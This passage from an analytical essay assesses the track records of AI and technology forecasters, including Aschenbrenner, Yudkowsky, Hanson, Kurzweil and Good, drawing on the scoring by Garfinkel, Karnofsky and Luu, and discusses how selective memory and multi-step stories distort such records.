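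Aschenbrenner expected officials to act late and then all at once, as they had with Covid and the atomic bomb. In early 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to the theatre, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. Albert Einstein wrote to the president about the bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941.

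A reply on LessWrong the next month agreed that AI would be powerful and essential to armies, but argued that this didn't have to lead to a state project. Electricity, steel and computing are also essential to armies, and governments mostly buy them like anyone else. An army can keep the design of a bomber secret without restricting everyone who understands electricity. On this view, nuclear weapons are a rare exception because they are weapons from the start, while a language model is more like electricity, since users have to combine it with their own tools and information before it has any military use.

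One reader thought AI was closer to nuclear weapons than the reply suggested. Electricity never had a step as difficult as enriching uranium, but AI needs advanced chips and enormous data centres, which a government can control. Another thought governments might recognise AI's importance only when it could already do research by itself. By then there might be too many chips and too much published knowledge for any government to take control.

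Gibbons shares Aschenbrenner's worry about leaving such decisions to a few chief executives, but she thinks the comparison with the Manhattan Project has misled policymakers. She wants the government to have time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and a race would make that harder. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should own the companies outright.

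Aschenbrenner's forecast is hard to score because he allowed for many kinds of project, including one resembling the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. If an ordinary defence contract is enough, he was right by July 2025. But he also predicted that the leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. Neither had happened by December 2026. His forecast that AI would bring in more than $100 billion a year by about 2026 was closer.

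The dispute with Anthropic supports both sides. Officials threatened to use emergency powers because they would not let a company decide how the military could use its model, much as Aschenbrenner expected. But when Anthropic refused, they bought from its competitors, which they could do because several companies had models of similar quality. If one company were far ahead and refused the government's terms, officials would have no equal competitor to turn to, and taking control of the company would look much more attractive.

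## Which ways of reasoning predicted well

The same person could reason well on one question and badly on another. Hanson expected an industry of many competing companies but admired Cyc, while Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc but expected a small team to build a mind. Scores for people therefore don't show which ways of thinking are worth copying, so the next table compares six methods, with one success and one failure for each.

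| Method | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | Moravec's 1998 curve for computing per dollar | Kurzweil's 2001 forecast for life expectancy |
| Applying ideas already tested elsewhere | Hanson on competing AI companies and shared designs | Hanson on Cyc |
| Reasoning from a new theory of intelligence | Yudkowsky on a general learner that could absorb knowledge unaided | The Singularity Institute's hope of building AI by about 2010 |
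| Arguing from a single analogy | A nuclear-style arms race | A second Manhattan Project |
| Assuming that future AI would resemble the programs of the day | The view in 2020 that larger language models would keep improving | The picture in 2008 of a team writing an AI in a basement |
| Deferring to experts who dismissed the subject | No AGI by 2010 | No need to prepare for AI in 2015 |

These examples are too few for estimating any method's success rate. They are more useful for working out what each method needed to succeed.

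### Trends and tested ideas

Moravec had a quantity that people could measure, decades of past values, and an industry with strong reasons to continue the trend. Kurzweil also had good data on life expectancy, but his forecast didn't follow it. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, put the actual gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Since 1950, life expectancy had been rising at a roughly steady or slowing rate. Extending that trend would have given Kurzweil a much more accurate forecast.

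A correct trend can also lead to a wrong conclusion. In 1998 the business futurist Patrick Dixon roughly foresaw how cheap phone lines would become, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. People who projected the price of computing made similar mistakes about software. Legg did better than most because he also had a specific expectation about algorithms.

In December 2008 Hanson wrote that it is far too easy to invent new theories, and that people should test them on nearby cases, where they know a lot, before applying them to the distant future. His ideas about how innovations leak between competitors had passed many such tests, and they turned out to be right about AI companies. But they applied to almost any industry, so he could not use them to predict which kind of AI would succeed, and on that question he gave too much weight to Lenat's judgement.

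Christiano's rule that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first led him to correctly expect large revenues before AGI. The rule was little help in predicting the jump in mathematics in 2026.

### New theories and single analogies

Yudkowsky's theory that learning matters more than stored knowledge was good enough to reject Cyc but not to build anything. Around 2001 he tried to describe all the components of a complete mind in *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Garfinkel, who had only skimmed it, knew of no promising later work that built on it.

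A person can see why a design will fail without being able to produce one that works. Yudkowsky also had no experiment that could have shown him early on that his design was incomplete. By contrast, researchers could test Cannell's 2015 argument that the brain is mostly one general learning system by training neural networks and seeing how many different abilities they picked up.

An analogy could predict well or badly depending on which part of it people used. Gwern and Yudkowsky both drew on biology. Gwern took the brain as proof that neural networks could think, while Yudkowsky took the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a sign that AI might improve abruptly. Gwern's argument has held up much better so far.

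The comparison with nuclear weapons was also partly right. Countries raced to build the bomb because they feared one another, and the same fear now drives the United States and China to compete over AI. But states had to pay for the bomb because it had no ordinary customers. AI has hundreds of millions of customers, so it has not been developed as a secret state project. People could have noticed this difference in advance by asking why each part of the nuclear history had happened.

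### Familiar programs and dismissive experts

People who pictured future AI as a better version of existing programs were wrong in 2008 and largely right in 2020, though in 2020 they left out reinforcement learning. By then, a measured trend supported their assumption. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published measurements showing that language models' errors fell steadily as the models got larger and trained with more data and compute. Nobody had a comparable curve for the hand-written programs of 2008.

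Someone who trusted the sceptical majority of AI researchers in 2000 would have correctly expected no AGI by 2010. This was fairly easy to get right, because most dramatic changes don't arrive in any particular decade. Trusting the majority then failed when the change was coming.

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (May 2026), Dylan Matthews describes his own version of this mistake. In 2015 he went to an effective altruism conference as a journalist and found people talking about AI far more than he had expected. He wrote in Vox that he feared a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement capable of helping the world's poorest people. He reasoned that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock, but none of that was happening.

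Matthews now thinks these institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or less interested in it. Most computer scientists had not foreseen how far neural networks would go. Their silence would have been good evidence against the arguments if they had examined and rejected them, but many had never examined them. The professors who told Goertzel's investors that human-level AI was centuries away may have known their own specialities well without having studied that question.

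### Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky

Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had published an essay treating human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel took the risk seriously but put the chance of such a catastrophe this century in the low to middle single-digit percentages. He argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other smart people who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

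He called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He also guessed there was about a 50 percent chance he would later want to correct something in the post.

The clearest example concerns nanotechnology, meaning here machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people would almost certainly misuse it deliberately, and that this could destroy the planet. He proposed building superintelligence first, which Garfinkel understood to be a large part of why the Singularity Institute was founded.

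Yudkowsky mentioned a graph projecting that the smallest thing people could manipulate would reach the size of an atom in about 2035. He set it aside because researchers had already moved single atoms with new microscopes. Nobody had built the machines he feared by 2010, or by December 2026, so the graph was a better guide than his reading of the news.

Garfinkel's other clear example is the expectation that a small team would build superhuman AI by about 2010. He considered his remaining examples more open to dispute. These include Yudkowsky's confidence in a sudden takeoff with little compute, and Yudkowsky's belief in the early 2010s, when the published arguments still had large gaps, that the chance of doom was around 50 percent.

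One of the disputed examples, Yudkowsky's forecast of economic growth, was extreme, but less so than Garfinkel's summary suggests. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had found it at least plausible for economic output to rise by twenty orders of magnitude, or a hundred billion billion times, in little more than a week. But a footnote quotes Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson that this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after the AI has nanotechnology. He expected some years of work before that.

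Garfinkel also thought, as another example, that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use mathematical results about consistent choices to argue that a capable AI will behave as if it is maximising a single goal. After readers suggested a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky, Garfinkel wrote that he might remove the example.

Yudkowsky's defenders objected most strongly to the old material. Both clear misses came from the same few years, and he had since disowned his writing from then. One reader compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few 20-year-olds become convinced that a technology will soon kill everyone, help to found an organisation because of it and then spend years on the problem. He also thought the earlier episode resembled Yudkowsky's later certainty about AI.

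Garfinkel is right that Yudkowsky's old forecasts belong in the record, and his list is enough to show that Yudkowsky's confidence alone should not persuade anyone. But two misses from one period don't establish a career-long habit, and a list of forecasts chosen because they failed can't show how often Yudkowsky was right.

### Judging original thinkers by their best ideas

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone breaking new ground, and that people with cleaner records had often made no big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought the main reason to listen to someone like him was to learn which ideas deserve attention, rather than to copy his exact probabilities.

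Another reader answered that the probabilities matter a great deal when someone has to decide what to fund. Suppose the choice is between preventing AI disasters and preventing deadly pandemics. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic can save humanity in only 1 case out of 10,000. If the chance is 50 percent, it can do so in 5,000 cases out of 10,000, which makes the pandemic work 5,000 times as valuable. The 99.99 percent figure was hearsay, and somebody else guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95 percent. Pandemic work would still be ten times as valuable at 50 percent as at 95 percent.

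Ngo's rule is also hard to use for choosing ideas in advance. In 1999, a reader looking for Yudkowsky's best idea might well have picked his prediction of a nanotechnology disaster, which he argued for as energetically as his ideas about AI. A person who offers a hundred bold ideas will usually have a better best idea than one who offers three, even if most of the hundred are wrong. The rule works well for deciding what to read, because reading a bad idea wastes only a few hours, but it works badly for deciding how to spend a career or a fortune.

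Garfinkel made the related point that the first person to take an unpopular theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. They may have become attached to it, and they may have been early simply because they were too confident given the evidence at the time.

### Whether taking AGI seriously was the forecast that counted

Yudkowsky's defenders also argued that he was right about the most important thing, that AGI deserved serious attention long before most people gave it any. One commenter thought that from about 2004 to 2014 he was the best person in the world to listen to on AGI and its risks. By this standard, his mistakes about programming languages and desktop computers hardly matter.

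I. J. Good's forecasting record is a useful test because he described the intelligence explosion before any of the forums existed. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who had moved from the Singularity Institute to Open Philanthropy, traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources.

| When Good wrote | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972 to 1989) |
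| 1962 | An explosion in science led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | A machine far more intelligent than any person | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | The same | 1994, give or take 10 years |

I. J. Good took AGI seriously earlier than Yudkowsky did, but every date he predicted for it was wrong. Anyone who had planned a career around his forecast of 1978 would have been ready more than forty years too soon. The forums' advantage was that they took AGI seriously early enough for people to prepare, but not so early that people would have to wait half a century.

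This part of the defence is strong, because even a 10 percent chance of AGI within a few decades would have been reason enough for some people to study it in 2010. But Yudkowsky shares the credit with Moravec, Kurzweil, Legg, Goertzel and many others, who also took AGI seriously and disagreed with him about how it would arrive. Their joint success is good evidence for paying attention to AGI, but it doesn't favour his theory over theirs.

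Matthews argues that the community as a whole predicted well. The people he met in 2015 included Chris Olah, who helped found Anthropic and the study of what happens inside neural networks; Amanda Askell, who later shaped the character of Anthropic's Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, who later started the AI safety group Redwood Research. They disagreed about the details, and two of them were not yet working on AI safety full-time, but they were all open to the possibility that AI would improve quickly and change society enormously.

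Matthews also cites more recent forecasts. At the end of 2024, Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, predicted AI's progress in 2025 very accurately, although AI companies earned much more than the two expected. Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. By May 2026, investment for the year was on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

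This evidence is encouraging but selective. Matthews discloses that he now works for Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed, and the people he names stayed in the field and did well. Anyone who gave up on AI after 2015 or predicted 2025 badly would be easy to forget.

Cotra's record also shows that accuracy over one year is weak evidence of accuracy over thirty, since she had to bring her 2020 forecast forward by more than a decade. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Luu quotes, found that experts' political and economic predictions became little better than chance about five years out. Matthews himself cites the Extropians as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong.

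### Scores for other futurists

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (June 2022) responded to a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future. Karnofsky commissioned the group Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their stories rather than for accurate forecasts, so choosing them did not favour people who had turned out to be right.

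The researchers spent about eight weeks on 475 files, covering roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction. They scored predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last column uses the same data but counts every unclear case and near miss as a failure.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Right, leaving out unclear cases | Right, counting them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
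| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Of the predictions that departed furthest from ordinary opinion, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein only 1 of 17. Karnofsky concluded that careful amateurs could do reasonably well, and that recent AI forecasts, which took far more work, deserved at least as much trust.

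Luu reached a much harsher conclusion that September. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored only definite predictions, exactly as written. Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, or 7 percent. Dixon got 10 percent right, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. Several others were too vague to score or had made too few predictions that had come due.

Luu compared the futurists with people remembered for good forecasts. The programmer Steve Yegge got 4.5 out of 9 on his 2004 predictions, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets. Luu thought the best forecasters understood their subjects in detail and examined their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything.

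The advice is sensible, but Luu's comparison exaggerates the difference. Luu chose the good forecasters from memory because they had been right. Caplan mostly bet against other people's wild claims, which is much easier than predicting a big change. Detailed knowledge wasn't always enough. Luu notes that Steve Ballmer saw "no chance" of the iPhone winning significant market share, though his information was as good as that of fellow Microsoft executives who had foreseen the internet's importance.

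Luu and Karnofsky also disagreed about how to score predictions. Arb had marked as correct some predictions that said only that something "may well" happen, and Luu refused to score those because nothing could prove them false. Luu also found a problem with the volunteers' ratings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. The published figures added up all the ratings, but some volunteers had skipped statements. When Luu averaged the ratings for each of the 105 statements, only 3 came out as "true" and 32 as "false". Averaging is strict because a few unconvinced raters can keep a mostly correct prediction out of the top category.

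Luu asked whether current AI forecasts were any better, and criticised Cotra's for depending on a guess about how much cheaper computing would become. Cotra's model gave a 34 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100 even if computers stopped improving, which Luu thought was too high. Luu was right that a guessed input could dominate the answer, but knowing this doesn't show which way a forecast will be wrong. The input that failed was the one for algorithms, not the price of computing, and it made the forecast too late.

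### How a record can mislead

Vague claims are easy to count as successes afterwards. The inventor Buckminster Fuller expected the world to adopt a realistic way of accounting for wealth, based on energy. Admirers later credited him with predicting Bitcoin because creating it uses energy, although it has almost nothing else in common with his system. Generous readings can also greatly raise the scores of clearer predictions. Luu scored Yegge's predictions at 50 percent as worded, but thought he would deserve 7 or 8 out of 9 if being roughly right were enough.

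Careless quotation can make a forecaster's record look worse than it was. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. People still use the quotation to mock early AI researchers, but Muehlhauser found that Minsky had denied saying it and that the article contained plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, including some that involve dealing with people face to face.

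Remembering only the successful forecasters can also make luck look like skill. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them will probably get all ten right and may seem skilled. Similarly, if the 95 dated AGI forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's study were spread evenly over a century, nearly five would fall within any given five-year period, so someone would look prophetic whenever AGI arrived in that century.

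The surviving forecasts aren't a random sample either. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A single forecaster can also benefit from selective memory, since someone who gets 4 percent of 500 predictions right still has 20 successes to advertise.

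Detailed stories mislead because every step has to come true. The basement story had at least five: a few insights would be enough, a small team would find them first, ordinary computers could run the result, the AI would then improve itself within weeks, and no rival would catch up. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

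A story made entirely of likely steps can still be unlikely. If it has five steps and each has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a 59 percent chance. At 60 percent per step, the chance is 8 percent. Extra detail makes a story less likely, even though it usually makes the story more convincing to readers.

The same arithmetic can also make people too sceptical. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 percent chance at each and arrived at about 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky used this example to warn against multiplying probabilities across a long list of steps. By this reasoning, a candidate who has passed several difficult stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the estimated chances at later stages should rise.

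A prediction may also come true in more than one way. If three independent stories each have a 33 percent chance and all lead to powerful AI, the chance that at least one comes true is about 70 percent. The broad claim that AI would change the world was therefore much more likely to be right than any detailed account of how it would happen.
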